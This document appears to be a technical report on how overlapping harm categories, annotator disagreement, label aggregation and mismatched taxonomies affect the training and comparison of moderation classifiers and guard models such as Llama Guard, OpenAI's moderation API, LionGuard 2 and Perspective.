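If a prompt that belongs in Violent Crimes is proposed for Hate, rejecting the proposal at the confirmation step removes it from Hate without adding it to Violent Crimes. Such prompts go into "Other", which holds 3,503 of the 8,270 prompts (42%). Rejected proposals account for only part of that total, because many of the prompts came from source datasets whose categories had no close equivalent. A count of violent prompts based on the Violent Crimes category will still miss the ones in "Other".

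Some of the proposed categories left out information from the source data. One source dataset scored each prompt on eight kinds of harm, and Abdelnasser and colleagues dropped the general "toxicity" score and kept only the harm with the highest remaining score. A prompt that scored high for both violence and an attack on someone's identity therefore reached the experts with only one proposed category, which they could accept without any sign that the other had applied.

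### Why annotators disagree

Better definitions can fix only some disagreements. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, distinguish three causes:

- Operational failure: an annotator misunderstands the task or carries it out wrongly.
- Policy ambiguity: the wording of the policy allows more than one reading.
- Value pluralism: annotators understand the policy but have different views of what is harmful.

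To tell these apart, the researchers built a simple model of each annotator from that annotator's existing labels. An AI system first identifies which concepts appear in a text, such as a chatbot changing the subject or a mention of a weapon. The simple model then learns which combinations of concepts lead that annotator to answer "unsafe". Because all the models use the same list of concepts, the researchers can compare them and find rules that one annotator seems to follow and another doesn't.

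They first tried this with two copies of GPT-4o as annotators, telling one to treat content about weapons as safe and the other to treat content about drugs as safe. The fitted models recovered this difference from the labels alone.

Oesterling and colleagues then applied the method to 350 conversations between people and a chatbot. Each conversation had labels from 123 annotators, who were supposed to judge whether the chatbot's response was safe. Some annotators marked a response unsafe because the user had written something harmful, even though the chatbot had responded safely. The researchers count this as an operational failure. Clearer instructions or a better form might fix it, but a more precise definition of hate or violence wouldn't, because these annotators were judging the wrong text.

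The same confusion can make a trained classifier perform much worse, as NVIDIA found with its guard model. The company's annotators labelled whole conversations, so "unsafe" could refer to the user's prompt, the model's response or both. When Ghosh and colleagues trained a model using these as response labels, its F1 for harmful responses was 0.511 on one test and 0.521 on another. With separate response labels from three language models, the scores were 0.753 and 0.789. The annotators had followed their instructions, and the problem came from using their conversation labels as response labels.

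Policy ambiguity caused two other patterns that Oesterling and colleagues found. Some annotators thought it unsafe for a chatbot to change the subject after a harmful message instead of objecting. Others thought it unsafe to ask a follow-up question about a harmful topic. The safety experts who provided the reference labels accepted both kinds of response. The policy didn't clearly settle either case, though a sentence or two about each could have done so.

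The evidence on values is thinner, with each example resting on a single conversation. Millennials tended to object when a chatbot responded warmly to a user's belief that the Earth was flat and then changed the subject, while older annotators were more likely to accept this. Annotators with a college degree objected to a response that suggested tea for a cough, and those with less education didn't. The researchers don't claim that age or education caused these differences. A policy could make the labels consistent by telling everyone how to label such responses, but it would have to choose one group's view over the other's.

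The study covers judgments of safe and unsafe, but the same causes plausibly apply to the choice of category. It is unclear whether OpenAI's harassment category includes hateful messages about protected groups, an ambiguity OpenAI could resolve with one sentence. An annotator who ticks the first suitable box and ignores the others makes an operational error. Whether a joke about old people and computers is hateful is partly a question of values. Oesterling and colleagues acknowledge that ambiguity and values are hard to separate, because making a vague rule precise often means deciding whose values it should follow.

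Annotators may also notice a harm that none of the categories describes. In *Just a strange pic*, Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025) asked 637 people to judge AI-generated images and their prompts, and collected 5,372 written comments. Fear was the most common emotion, with 233 mentions. Nearly half of these concerned violent images, but the next largest group concerned images marked as not harmful. Some of these annotators may have been frightened by an image and still decided that it did no harm. Others may have answered "not harmful" because they found no category for what bothered them, a problem that sharper definitions of the existing categories wouldn't solve.

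### Turning several answers into one label

Most projects collect several labels for each item and then combine them, often by majority vote. This works well when one answer is correct and the others are mistakes, but less well when several answers are correct.

One image in the study by Wang and colleagues showed a secretary sitting on a table. Annotators chose "sexual" as a reason for harm 19 times and "stereotype" 18 times. One annotator explained that the image relied on a stereotype of secretaries as sexualised women, which makes both reasons correct. A dataset that kept only the most common answer would record the image as sexual by a margin of one vote.

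Ghosh and colleagues used majority vote to decide whether each item in NVIDIA's dataset was unsafe, a simpler question than which harm category it belonged to. At least three people labelled each of the 29,048 items, and about 74% of their labels agreed. Each person could choose harm categories, Safe, or Needs Caution (for ambiguous cases). The team counted any harm category as a vote for "unsafe". If one annotator chose Hate, another Harassment and a third Violence, the item would be unanimously unsafe even though no category had a majority. The safety label can therefore be much more reliable than the category labels behind it.

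The majority labels were Unsafe for 15,012 items, Safe for 10,196 and Needs Caution for 3,840. The team trained its models to treat Needs Caution as safe, although it could have treated it as unsafe. This choice determined the label for 13% of the items. A middle option helps annotators who are unsure, but it also adds another boundary they can disagree about. When Abdelnasser and colleagues had two experts judge 1,440 chatbot responses, the experts agreed on 86% of them with two safety levels and 78% with three.

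Ghosh and colleagues combined category labels in several ways. For one chart, they gave each unsafe item a single primary category, the one that most annotators chose, and broke ties at random, such as one between Hate and Violence. Another chart counts an item under every category that at least one annotator chose. The random tie-breaking affects only the first chart, because the trained model can return a list of categories. When three language models labelled the responses, the team took a majority vote on safety but kept every category that any of the three had named.

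A category's size can change considerably depending on whether a label requires a majority of annotators or only one. Suppose harassment applies to a certain kind of hateful message, but each annotator ticks it only 40% of the time because hate seems more prominent. If three annotators work independently, at least two will tick harassment for 35% of these messages, and at least one will for 78%. Requiring only one tick therefore finds more than twice as much harassment in these messages as a majority vote.

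Keeping every category that any annotator ticked also keeps more mistakes. If three annotators each independently tick an extra category by mistake for 5% of messages, at least one of them will do so for 14% of messages, while a majority will for less than 1%. Majority vote removes careless ticks, but it also removes categories that people often overlook, and NVIDIA's instruction to choose the minimum set of categories makes such omissions more likely.

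Majority vote can also hide a consistent minority view. Oesterling and colleagues compared models of how different demographic groups judge safety with a model of the majority's judgments. For most groups, they found rules that picked out responses the group considered unsafe and the majority considered safe. A classifier trained only on the majority's labels would learn to treat these responses as safe. They suggest adding the minority groups' rules to the majority's, so that the combined model flags a response if any group's rule applies. Because the added rules can only make a response more likely to count as unsafe, the combined model would catch more of what each group objects to but also flag more responses that most people accept.

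### One choice or several yes-or-no answers

A classifier can treat categories as competing answers to one question or as separate questions. If they compete, engineers usually use a softmax function. It converts the model's raw scores z₁, …, zₙ into probabilities that add up to 1:

p_c = exp(z_c) / Σₖ exp(zₖ)

If they are separate questions, each category gets its own probability, which doesn't depend on the others:

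p_c = 1 / (1 + exp(−z_c))

Suppose annotators can choose only one label for messages that are clearly both hate and harassment, and they label 60% as hate and 40% as harassment. The usual training method pushes each probability towards the share of similar examples with that label, so a softmax classifier learns to give such a message 0.6 for hate and 0.4 for harassment. These scores reflect the annotators' habits, though they can be mistaken for doubt about what the message is.

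If the company flags only scores above 0.7, it will flag this message under neither category. If it takes the highest score, it will put all such messages under hate. On a test set labeled by the same annotators, 40% of those decisions would then count as errors, although hate was a correct answer every time. More training data of the same kind wouldn't fix either problem.

With separate outputs, both scores can approach 1, but only if annotators tick every category that applies. If they give each message only one label, an empty harassment box counts as "no", and the scores settle at 0.6 and 0.4 again. A company that switches to a multi-label classifier without relabelling its data may therefore see no improvement on overlapping messages.

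Many guard models use neither method. Llama Guard and NVIDIA's model write their answers as text, including a list of the categories that apply. They can name several categories, but they learn how many to list from their training examples, so if annotators usually stop after one, the model probably will too.

In the Arabic study, the annotators and the classifier had trouble with some of the same boundaries. Zaghouani and colleagues trained the language model MARBERTv2 on their prompts and tested it on 4,810 others. It made only 143 mistakes about whether a prompt was safe, but it got the category wrong about 10% of the time. It confused harassment with harming others 93 times, counting mistakes in both directions. It also confused bullying with harming others 22 times and with harassment 14 times. By contrast, it correctly classified 98.6% of adult content, the category with the highest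 agreement between annotators.

This fits the idea that the classifier learned the annotators' confusion, but two results suggest that some errors had other causes. The model confused harming others with self-harm 53 times, although annotators agreed fairly well on self-harm. Similar wording may explain these errors, since both kinds of prompt describe injuries. The model also did much worse in some dialects than in others, with an average F1 across categories of 0.91 for Modern Standard Arabic and 0.69 for Moroccan Arabic. The categories had the same definitions in both, so most of that gap probably comes from the model's weaker ability to process Moroccan Arabic.

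Zaghouani and colleagues conclude that refining the annotation scheme may help more than using a larger model. That seems right for harassment, bullying and harming others, where people disagreed too. Refining the scheme wouldn't help much with Moroccan Arabic.

Rewriting the definitions may not be enough if the labelled examples stay the same. Ghosh and colleagues trained one version of their model with full category descriptions in its instructions and another with only the category names. Across four tests of whether content was harmful, the average F1 was 0.812 with the descriptions and 0.813 without them. They suspect that the underlying model had already learned what the hazard names meant. The tests didn't measure whether the descriptions helped the model distinguish between categories, which is where they would matter most. Still, the result suggests that the examples and the model's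 earlier training had more influence than the written policy.

### The categories that Llama Guard learns to ignore

Meta's first Llama Guard had a training method that could turn an overlap between categories into a wrong "safe" label. Inan and colleagues wanted developers to be able to delete a category from the model's instructions and have the model stop enforcing it. To teach this, they altered some of the training examples in two ways:

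- They removed some categories that the message did not violate and left the correct answer as it was.
- They removed every category that the message did violate and changed the correct answer to "safe".

If an insult violates only the hate category and that category is removed from the instructions, "safe" is the correct answer because the message violates none of the remaining categories.

An altered training example wrongly labels a message "safe" if the message violates a category that the annotators didn't record. The altered instructions omit only the recorded categories, so they still forbid the message under the unrecorded one. This is an inference from the training method, not something that Inan and colleagues measured.

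The annotators appear to have recorded only one category for each prompt. Meta's counts for the six categories add up to exactly 6,769, the number of unsafe prompts, which would be very unlikely if some prompts had two categories. If the annotators did record only one, any prompt that fitted two categories is missing a label.

Meta's precedence rule put a request for help stealing a gun under Guns & Illegal Weapons. When that category is removed from the instructions, the request should fall under the residual category, Criminal Planning, because it fits nowhere else. But the altered example would still train the model to answer "safe".

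A hunting shop might remove the Guns & Illegal Weapons category so that its chatbot can discuss rifles, and expect Criminal Planning to keep catching requests about theft. If the model had learned from enough examples like the one above, it could let through requests for help stealing guns.

How often this happens depends on how many of the altered examples violated a remaining category. Llama Guard had only six broad categories, which leaves less room for overlap than a long list, and many correctly altered examples would counteract the incorrect ones during training. A developer could test for the problem by collecting messages that clearly violate two categories, deleting one category from the instructions, and seeing whether the model still flags the messages under the other.

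Removing categories that annotators didn't mark as violated carries no such risk. Even if they missed a violation and its category is removed, the recorded category is still in the instructions, so "unsafe" is still the right answer. The problem arises only from treating an incomplete list of violations as complete. Meta could have avoided it by asking annotators to record every category that applied, at least for the examples it planned to alter.

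### Combining datasets with different categories

Engineers often train a classifier on several datasets at once, so the training data combines the category boundaries of several schemes. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (Mo, Wen and colleagues, 2026) combined items from nine datasets into a benchmark called GuardZoo. GuardZoo contains 32,460 conversations, including 9,219 from NVIDIA's dataset and 1,679 from OpenAI's. Some of the source datasets had similar categories under different names, and others recorded only whether an item was safe.

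The team first matched similar categories, which left 19. It then merged some that often occurred together, such as hate speech and discrimination, to reach 15. This cut the number of pairs that could overlap from 171 to 105, but nobody can use the new labels to count hate speech and discrimination separately.

Mo and colleagues found that converting the old labels to the new categories introduced mismatches and errors, so they relabelled everything. Three language models, from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, labelled each item as safe or unsafe and listed the categories it violated. The team accepted the labels only if all three models agreed on both, which happened for 20,133 items (62%). People decided the labels for the remaining 12,327.

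Those 12,327 items don't measure how often categories overlap, because the models' labels may have differed on safety, category or both. The 62% is also a poor measure of agreement on categories. An item that all three models label safe needs no category, so the accepted items probably include a disproportionate number of safe ones. And if all three models tend to label the most obvious harm and omit a second one, the team would have accepted the incomplete answer without anyone checking it.

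In the final dataset, 35.17% of the unsafe items fall into more than one category. This share must have been the same or higher before the final merger, because an item that was both hate speech and discrimination now counts as having one category instead of two. Allowing only one label per item would have removed at least one correct category from more than a third of the unsafe items.

Models that Mo and colleagues trained on GuardZoo were much better at detecting harm than at identifying its category. The single model that did best on categories, a version of the guard model Qwen3Guard, had an F1 of 91.3% for detecting unsafe items but averaged 70.5% across the 15 categories. Unclear boundaries probably explain part of this gap, but choosing the right categories out of 15 is harder than detecting harm even when the definitions are perfect, and some categories had few training examples.

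Mo and colleagues offer another explanation, which they call task interference. They argue that it is hard for one model to learn many different boundaries at once. They therefore trained five smaller models to specialise in different areas, such as cybersecurity and physical harm, and another model to choose which specialists process each item. The average F1 across categories rose from 70.5% to 71.0%.

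The specialists' limited gain suggests that interference is not the main problem. They did better on data from two sources that the team had left out of training, where a version of the system reached an F1 of 53.1% when all category decisions counted equally, compared with 46.4% for the best single model tested. Specialisation therefore seems to help with unfamiliar data, but it leaves most of the original gap in place. A specialist in social harms still has to learn the boundaries between those harms from the same labels.

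### Why rare categories score worse

OpenAI reports the accuracy of its moderation API as the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which summarises the model's precision across all levels of recall. A perfect model scores 1. The model scores 0.832 for harassment but only 0.637 for harassment/threatening, which looks at first like evidence of unclear category boundaries.

The boundary between the two could well be hard to learn, because it isn't always clear whether harassment also "includes violence", as with the message about deserving a beating. Annotators who disagreed about such messages would have given the model inconsistent examples.

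But AUPRC also falls when a category is rare, even if the model is equally good at recognising it. Let π be the share of messages that belong to the category, R the recall and F the share of other messages that the model flags by mistake. Then:

precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

Suppose a model catches 80% of the true cases and wrongly flags 1% of everything else. If 5% of messages belong to the category, 81% of the flags will be correct. If only 1% belong to it, the figure falls to 45% because there are fewer true cases, even though the model is just as good at telling the messages apart. A model that guesses at random has an AUPRC roughly equal to π, the share of messages in the category, so the baseline score also depends on how common the category is.

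Harassment/threatening is a subset of harassment, so if the labels are consistent it can't be more common than harassment, and it is probably much rarer. That rarity alone could explain some of the difference between 0.832 and 0.637, but the scores don't show how much.

OpenAI could find out by testing both categories on samples with the same proportion of true cases. If harassment/threatening still scored much lower, OpenAI could then read the messages the model had wrongly flagged as threatening. If most were insults with some violent language, the boundary with ordinary harassment would be the likely cause. If most were harmless, such as jokes between friends or lines from a film, the model would have a more general problem recognising threats.

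## Can two moderation systems be compared when their categories differ?

A company choosing between OpenAI's moderation API and Llama Guard might want to know which detects hate better. To find out, it needs test messages labelled according to a particular definition of hate. OpenAI's and Meta's definitions cover different messages, so any test will measure at least one tool against a definition its developers didn't use.

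Inan and colleagues ran into this problem in 2023, when they compared the first Llama Guard with other tools. Some categories had no counterpart in the other tools (Perspective has nothing for self-harm), and other matches were unclear. They also pointed out that two schemes with perfectly matched categories could still differ on which content they forbid. They used three scoring conventions, which can give very different results for the same set of answers.

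### Three ways to score the same answers

The simplest convention ignores categories. It takes the highest score that a tool gives a message in any category:

ŷᵢ = max(ŷ₁,ᵢ, ŷ₂,ᵢ, …, ŷₙ,ᵢ)

Tools with different categories can be compared by using each tool's highest category score for a message as its overall score. If a tool gives a threat against a mosque 0.2 for hate and 0.9 for violence, the overall score is 0.9. That counts as a correct detection even if the annotators labelled the threat only as hate, so the overall score doesn't show whether the tool and the annotators found the same harm. This method can also put tools with more categories at a disadvantage. If each category wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages, and the mistakes are independent, a tool with four categories flags 3.9% of harmless messages and a tool with 13 flags 12.2%.

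"One against all" tests one category at a time and treats every other message as a negative, including messages with other harms. Flagging an insult as hate therefore counts against a system as much as flagging a recipe as hate.

"One against benign" also tests one category at a time, but it removes messages with other harms, so confusing harassment with hate doesn't lower a system's score. Inan and colleagues warn that this can make results look too good, because the removed messages are often the hardest to tell apart from the category being tested.

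Suppose a test set has 100 hateful messages, 100 harassing messages and 800 benign ones. Classifier A flags 80 hateful, 60 harassing and 40 benign messages as hate. If the harassing and benign messages both count as negatives, it has 100 false positives and its precision is 80/180, or 44%. If only the benign messages count as negatives, it has 40 false positives and its precision is 80/120, or 67%. Its recall is 80% either way. Classifier B flags 60 hateful, 5 harassing and 40 benign messages as hate.

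| Scoring convention | F1 of classifier A | F1 of classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Hate against all other messages | 0.57 | 0.59 |
| Hate against benign messages only | 0.73 | 0.60 |
| Any harm against benign messages | 0.74 | 0.43 |

The last row assumes that neither classifier flags anything under another category. B wins narrowly under the first convention and loses clearly under the other two. A vendor could pick a convention that favours its own product without changing any of the product's answers.

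Overlapping categories make the first row harder to interpret. Suppose 30 of the 60 harassing messages that A flagged were also hateful, but the annotators could give each message only one label. If they had recorded both labels, A would have 110 true positives, 70 false positives and 20 misses, and its F1 would be 0.71 instead of 0.57.

### Two conventions in one comparison

For results by category, Inan and colleagues used one-vs-all scoring for Llama Guard and one-vs-benign scoring for its competitors. They did this because Llama Guard can be instructed to look for a single category, whereas it was unclear which of OpenAI's fixed categories corresponded to Criminal Planning.

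This choice appears to favour the competitors, but some of their scores are extremely low. On self-harm prompts, Llama Guard had an F1 of 0.852 and GPT-4 had 0.075. GPT-4 flagged every self-harm prompt in the test, but its precision was 0.039.

The team probably counted a competitor's flag for any harm as a flag for the category being tested. The published precision and recall figures imply that GPT-4 wrongly flagged about 620 harmless prompts in each of the tests for self-harm, drugs, weapons and sexual content. These are presumably the same prompts, counted again for each category. The test set had only about 25 self-harm prompts, so 620 false alarms reduced precision to almost nothing. In Violence & Hate, which had more than 400 prompts, a similar number of false alarms left precision at 0.379.

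For Llama Guard, each category's score counted false alarms only in that category. The results by category therefore show that GPT-4 flagged many harmless prompts under some category, but they show little about how well it recognises self-harm. The gap was much smaller when the team ignored categories, with an F1 of 0.872 for Llama Guard and 0.816 for GPT-4.

Even when categories were ignored, each company's system scored higher than the other's on that company's own test. On Meta's prompts, Llama Guard had an AUPRC of 0.945 and OpenAI's API had 0.764. On OpenAI's test set, OpenAI's API was slightly ahead, at 0.856 to 0.847. Llama Guard also led by 0.626 to 0.588 on ToxicChat, a more neutral test because it consists of real conversations that neither company had labelled.

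Researchers could replace the categories in Llama Guard's instructions, so they were able to measure how much a mismatch in categories matters. With Meta's categories, the model scored 0.837 on OpenAI's test set. The score rose to 0.847 with short descriptions of OpenAI's categories, and to 0.872 when a few examples of each category were added. The examples helped more than the descriptions, perhaps because they showed the model where OpenAI drew the line.

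### Building a crosswalk

To get results by category from several tools, auditors usually build a crosswalk, a table that maps each tool's categories to those of the test. *LIONGUARD 2* (Tan, Chua and colleagues, 2025) gives a detailed example. LionGuard 2, a moderation classifier for the Singapore government, has six categories: Hateful, Insults, Sexual, Violence, Self-Harm and Misconduct. The team mapped the categories of six competing systems to these, and did the same with the labels of several benchmarks, including BeaverTails and SORRY-Bench, which contain harmful requests to chatbots.

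Many of the matches are easy, such as one self-harm category with another. These are harder:

| Original category | Category in the crosswalk | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard: Defamation | Insults | Most insults make no false factual claim |
| OpenAI: harassment/threatening | Violence | The flag no longer counts as detecting an insult |
| Azure: Hate | Insults or Hateful | One flag can't show which of the two applies |
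| BeaverTails: Hate Speech, Offensive Language | Insults | A tool that calls the hate speech hateful is wrong |
| SORRY-Bench: Violent Crimes | Misconduct | Llama Guard's category of the same name maps to both Violence and Misconduct |

These decisions affect the scores on RabakBench, a test set written for Singapore. The table gives F1 scores as percentages. The first column is for messages in Singlish, an English-based mixture of Singapore's languages, regardless of category. "Discriminatory" is the milder of the two levels of Hateful.

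| System | Any harm (Singlish) | Discriminatory | Insults | Violence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LionGuard 2 | 88.1 | 72.6 | 56.1 | 40.0 |
| AWS Bedrock Guardrails | 69.6 | 71.2 | 29.8 | 56.5 |
| Azure AI Content Safety | 66.0 | 24.5 | 44.1 | No figure |
| OpenAI Moderation | 64.0 | 43.0 | 50.5 | 57.7 |
| Google Cloud Model Armor | 62.5 | 56.1 | 40.7 | No figure |
| Llama Guard 4 | 60.6 | 50.1 | 3.0 | 25.6 |

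Llama Guard 4 has a very low score for insults, 3.0, but Meta's scheme has no category for harassment, so the crosswalk uses Defamation in its place. A buyer can infer from the score that Llama Guard 4 won't label insults as such, but not that it would fail to recognise them if it had a suitable category.

Azure has no figure for violence, although violence is one of its four categories. This may be because the crosswalk maps that category to "Violence or Misconduct".

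A crosswalk can also count one correct answer as two errors. Tan and colleagues define hate by eight traits, taken from Singapore's constitution and its guidelines on fair employment. Sexual orientation isn't among them, so abuse of gay people counts as an insult. OpenAI's definition of hate does include sexual orientation. If OpenAI's API flags a homophobic message only as hate, the flag is correct under OpenAI's definition, but the crosswalk records a false positive for hate and a miss for insults.

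LionGuard 2's large lead in the first column has at least two possible causes. RabakBench uses the same taxonomy as LionGuard 2, and its messages are in the kind of language LionGuard 2 was trained on. On OpenAI's test set, where LionGuard 2 has neither advantage, it scored 70.5, slightly below Azure and further below the other five competitors.

Language probably accounts for much of the lead. When Tan and colleagues trained the classifier only on comments from Singapore, its average F1 was 80.3, and 45.3 when they used only public English datasets. They had relabelled the English data under their own taxonomy, so different category definitions can't explain the gap.

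The scoring rule may also have made a difference. The team counted a competitor's answer as "unsafe" if any relevant category passed the threshold. For LionGuard 2, the team used the system's separate safe-or-unsafe output. On the Singlish messages, this output flagged 10% of items for which none of LionGuard 2's categories passed the threshold. Scoring all the systems by the competitors' rule would have made the comparison easier to interpret.

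### When most categories have no match

Sometimes a crosswalk leaves out most of a tool's categories. Antypas, Sen and colleagues (2024), in *Sensitive Content Classification in Social Media*, collected 8,000 posts from X and labelled them for conflictual language, profanity, sexual content, drugs, self-harm and spam. They used this dataset, X-Sensitive, to test several models, including Llama Guard 2. They could use only five of Llama Guard 2's 11 categories: one for hate, one for self-harm and three for sexual content. They left out the other six, such as Privacy and Indiscriminate Weapons, and none of the five they used matched profanity, drugs or spam.

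Even for hate, the categories matched only partly. Annotators had originally separated hate speech from other conflictual language, but they agreed so little that the team merged the two. Llama Guard 2 had only its Hate category to cover the merged label, which included every kind of verbal attack, and its F1 was 16.1%. OpenAI's API, whose harassment categories were counted along with its hate categories, scored 63.1%.

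The merged label makes it impossible to tell whether Llama Guard 2 missed hate speech or correctly left ordinary insults alone. Antypas and colleagues released the individual annotators' answers, so another team could test Llama Guard 2 on only the posts that annotators called hate speech. The annotators' low agreement would make this test less reliable, but it would at least match a category the model uses.

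Researchers can miscount the categories they compare. Antypas and colleagues write that OpenAI's API has 18 categories and that they mapped 15 of them. Their list includes seven categories twice, under different spellings such as "self_harm" and "self-harm". Without the duplicates, the list has 11 categories, and they mapped all but the two for violence.

A team can avoid mapping categories between schemes by relabelling all the test data under one scheme, as Mo and colleagues did for GuardZoo. That makes the labels consistent, but a tool with fixed categories still reports results in its own categories.

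### Five commercial APIs on four datasets

In their audit *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann and colleagues tried to keep mismatched categories from affecting the results. In 2024, they sent about five million queries to five commercial APIs, using four datasets with equal proportions of hateful and harmless text. For each API, they listed the available categories, chose those that best fitted each dataset, and used the highest score among them. This required some judgement because some services didn't clearly define their categories.

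The hate in Civil Comments and HateXplain is mostly explicit, such as slurs, while ToxiGen and the Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC) contain more implicit hate, which relies on stereotypes or insinuation. The table shows the share of items that each API classified correctly. Guessing would score about 50%.

| API | Civil Comments | HateXplain | ToxiGen | SBIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 92.2% | 70.2% | 70.4% | 80.1% |
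| OpenAI Moderation | 78.6% | 78.0% | 70.3% | 67.4% |
| Perspective | 87.8% | 70.6% | 61.6% | 60.1% |
| Microsoft Azure Content Moderator | 75.8% | 69.0% | 59.8% | 62.7% |
| Google text moderation | 69.9% | 66.4% | 62.7% | 64.4% |

Amazon's API came first on three datasets, though its lead on ToxiGen was negligible. Perspective was a strong second on Civil Comments but last on SBIC. A company that consulted only one of these tests could reach opposite conclusions about Perspective depending on which one it chose.

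Some of the apparent errors may come from the datasets' definitions of hate. Two of the researchers read a sample of about 2,000 errors. They judged 7% to 12% of the supposed misses not to be hateful, depending on the API, and 2% to 13% of the supposed false alarms to be hateful. They were unsure about many others. They agreed with each other only moderately (kappa was about 0.6), so these shares are rough, but they are large enough to matter when two APIs differ by a point or two.

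In another experiment, they took sentences that named a marginalised group, replaced the name with that of a dominant group, and compared the scores that the same API gave the two versions. This required no crosswalk and no labels for hate. Averaged over the APIs, sentences with the word "gay" scored 0.24 higher than their counterparts, while the difference for the label "LGBTQ+" was only 0.05. Because each API is compared only with itself, the test can reveal a bias whatever the API's definition of hate. It is less suitable for ranking APIs by the size of their bias, because a difference of 0.24 may represent a larger bias on one API's scale than on another's.

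### Does a safe-or-unsafe score avoid the problem?

Many benchmarks report only whether a tool correctly labeled each item safe or unsafe, which removes the need to map categories. A threat against a mosque counts as detected whether the tool classifies it as hate or violence. This may be enough for a company that blocks all harmful content in the same way.

But a tool is still likely to miss harms that its developers never meant it to detect. When Inan and colleagues tested OpenAI's API at a threshold of 0.5, it caught only 25% of the prompts that were unsafe under Meta's policy. In 2023, OpenAI's list had no categories for general crime, weapons or drugs, and about 69% of Meta's unsafe prompts belonged to those three groups. Weighting the published recall for each category by its size in Meta's data gives a recall of about 40% for harms that OpenAI's list covered and 18% for the rest.

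If wₖ is the share of the unsafe items with harm k, and rₖ is the tool's recall for that harm, then:

overall recall = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

OpenAI's API detected 40% of the unsafe prompts from harms that OpenAI covered and 18% of the rest. The covered harms accounted for 31% of the unsafe prompts, so the API's overall recall was 0.31 × 0.40 + 0.69 × 0.18, or about 25%. If they had accounted for 90%, its recall would have been about 38%. The result therefore depends partly on how many examples of each harm a benchmark includes.

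X-Sensitive has a similar imbalance. Profanity appears in 30% of its posts and in more than 60% of those labelled sensitive. OpenAI's API has no category for profanity, so a binary score on this dataset partly measures whether the API flags swearing, which the API isn't meant to do.

Comparisons also depend on how strict each system's threshold for flagging text is. On ToxiGen, Hartmann and colleagues found that Perspective wrongly flagged only 1.2% of harmless texts but missed 75.4% of hateful ones. Amazon's API flagged more harmless texts (7.2%), missed fewer hateful ones (51.9%) and had higher accuracy. The team also calculated the area under the ROC curve, which doesn't depend on the threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen hateful text gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Perspective ranked the texts better by this measure (82.9% to Amazon's 79.2%),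 and a lower threshold would have caught more of the hateful ones.

Some benchmarks reward strictness without penalizing false positives. Tan and colleagues point out that SimpleSafetyTests and SORRY-Bench contain only unsafe prompts, so they measure only recall. LionGuard 2 scored 100% on SimpleSafetyTests, but a tool that flagged every prompt would get the same score.

### When another policy changes the labels

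The labels "safe" and "unsafe" also depend on a policy. In *CourtGuard*, Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues (2026) tested how much, using a system of the same name in which one AI model argues that a chatbot's response breaks a written policy, a second defends the response, and a third decides. They looked for cases where the system's verdict under MLCommons's or OpenAI's policies contradicted a benchmark's label, and changed the label only if all three human auditors agreed with the system.

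The auditors changed 14.67% of the labels they used from BeaverTails and 14.44% of those from ToxicChat, or about one in seven. For example, they changed one BeaverTails label from unsafe to safe, for an exchange about whether a pellet gun or a BB gun would hurt more.

Suleymanov and colleagues stress that a changed label doesn't mean the benchmark was wrong. The benchmarks label different things. BeaverTails labels a question and its answer together, so a dangerous question with a harmless answer can be labeled safe. ToxicChat labels whether a conversation is toxic and whether the user tried to trick the chatbot, and some of its conversations contain no chatbot response. CourtGuard treats an empty response as safe, since it can't help anyone do harm, even if the user's message was vile.

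The new labels changed the ranking of some systems. On BeaverTails, a guard model called X-Guard was originally more accurate than JailJudge's fine-tuned model, at 72% to 67%. Scoring the same answers against the new labels put JailJudge's model ahead, at 79% to 76%.

CourtGuard's own accuracy on BeaverTails rose from 75% to 89%, but the method practically guaranteed an improvement. The auditors reviewed only cases where CourtGuard disagreed with the benchmark, so every label they changed turned one of CourtGuard's errors into a correct answer. They did not review any mistakes that CourtGuard and the benchmark shared. The gains of other systems, such as WildGuard's rise from 80% to 89%, are better evidence that the new labels don't just reflect CourtGuard's peculiarities.

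Some of the auditors' label changes are debatable. In one exchange, a user asked how to find Los Angeles "chop shops", where thieves take apart stolen cars. The chatbot suggested contacting the police, the vehicle licensing office and local scrapyards. The auditors changed the label from safe to unsafe because the response gave guidance on finding businesses connected to car theft. Another reader of the same policy could reasonably object that advice to contact the police is unlikely to help a car thief.

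The choice of policy also affects a system's accuracy against fixed labels. On JailJudge's benchmark, one version of CourtGuard was 84.0% accurate when it consulted only MLCommons's policy and 88.7% when it also consulted OpenAI's. The underlying model and the test were the same. A difference of that size between two products could therefore come entirely from their policies.

### What the end of Perspective means for research

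For years, researchers could avoid some of these difficulties by using Perspective. If two teams both measured toxicity with it, their results used the same definition, whatever its faults. Hartmann and colleagues report that researchers widely used Perspective to identify toxic posts, compare online communities, and measure the toxicity of language model output. Some treated its scores as the correct answers when evaluating other tools.

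After Perspective closes at the end of 2026, researchers can still reanalyse old scores but can't score new text on the same scale. Researchers who have tracked a forum with Perspective since 2020 will need another tool for 2027, and a change in their results after the switch could come from the forum or from the tool.

Suppose Perspective rates 10% of a forum's messages as toxic in 2026, and a replacement flags 7% in 2027. If the replacement would have flagged only 6% of the 2026 messages, toxicity has risen by the replacement's standard, even though the reported rate fell. Researchers can check this by running the new tool on the old messages, if they kept the text as well as the scores.

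This overlap can connect two series of figures, but it can't make the two tools measure the same thing. Perspective's toxicity attribute includes rude comments that target nobody, while OpenAI's harassment category requires a target. If people on the forum swear more in 2027 without insulting each other more, Perspective's figure would probably have risen, but OpenAI's might not. A conversion rate based on the 2026 messages would then be wrong for 2027.

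There is also no obvious category to use instead. Antypas and colleagues matched Perspective's toxicity attribute to conflictual language, which covers both hate and harassment in OpenAI's scheme. HateBench matched Perspective's identity attacks to OpenAI's hate category. Two teams that each replace Perspective with OpenAI's API could therefore choose different categories, and their results would no longer be comparable.

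Perspective's definitions will also persist in models trained on its scores. Antypas and colleagues, for example, used Perspective to label more than 50 datasets for sexual content and trained their own classifier on the results. Such a classifier is an imperfect substitute because it will have learned some of Perspective's mistakes and added others. Once Perspective has closed, researchers will be able to compare the two only on texts that Perspective has already scored.

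## How do overlapping categories distort figures on how common a harm is?

Prevalence is the share of all content, or of all views, that falls in a category, such as the share of a forum's messages that are toxic. Companies publish prevalence figures to show how well they protect users, and readers use them to judge which harms are growing. When two categories overlap, the figure for each depends partly on how the company counts content that fits both.

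### Items, views and enforcement actions

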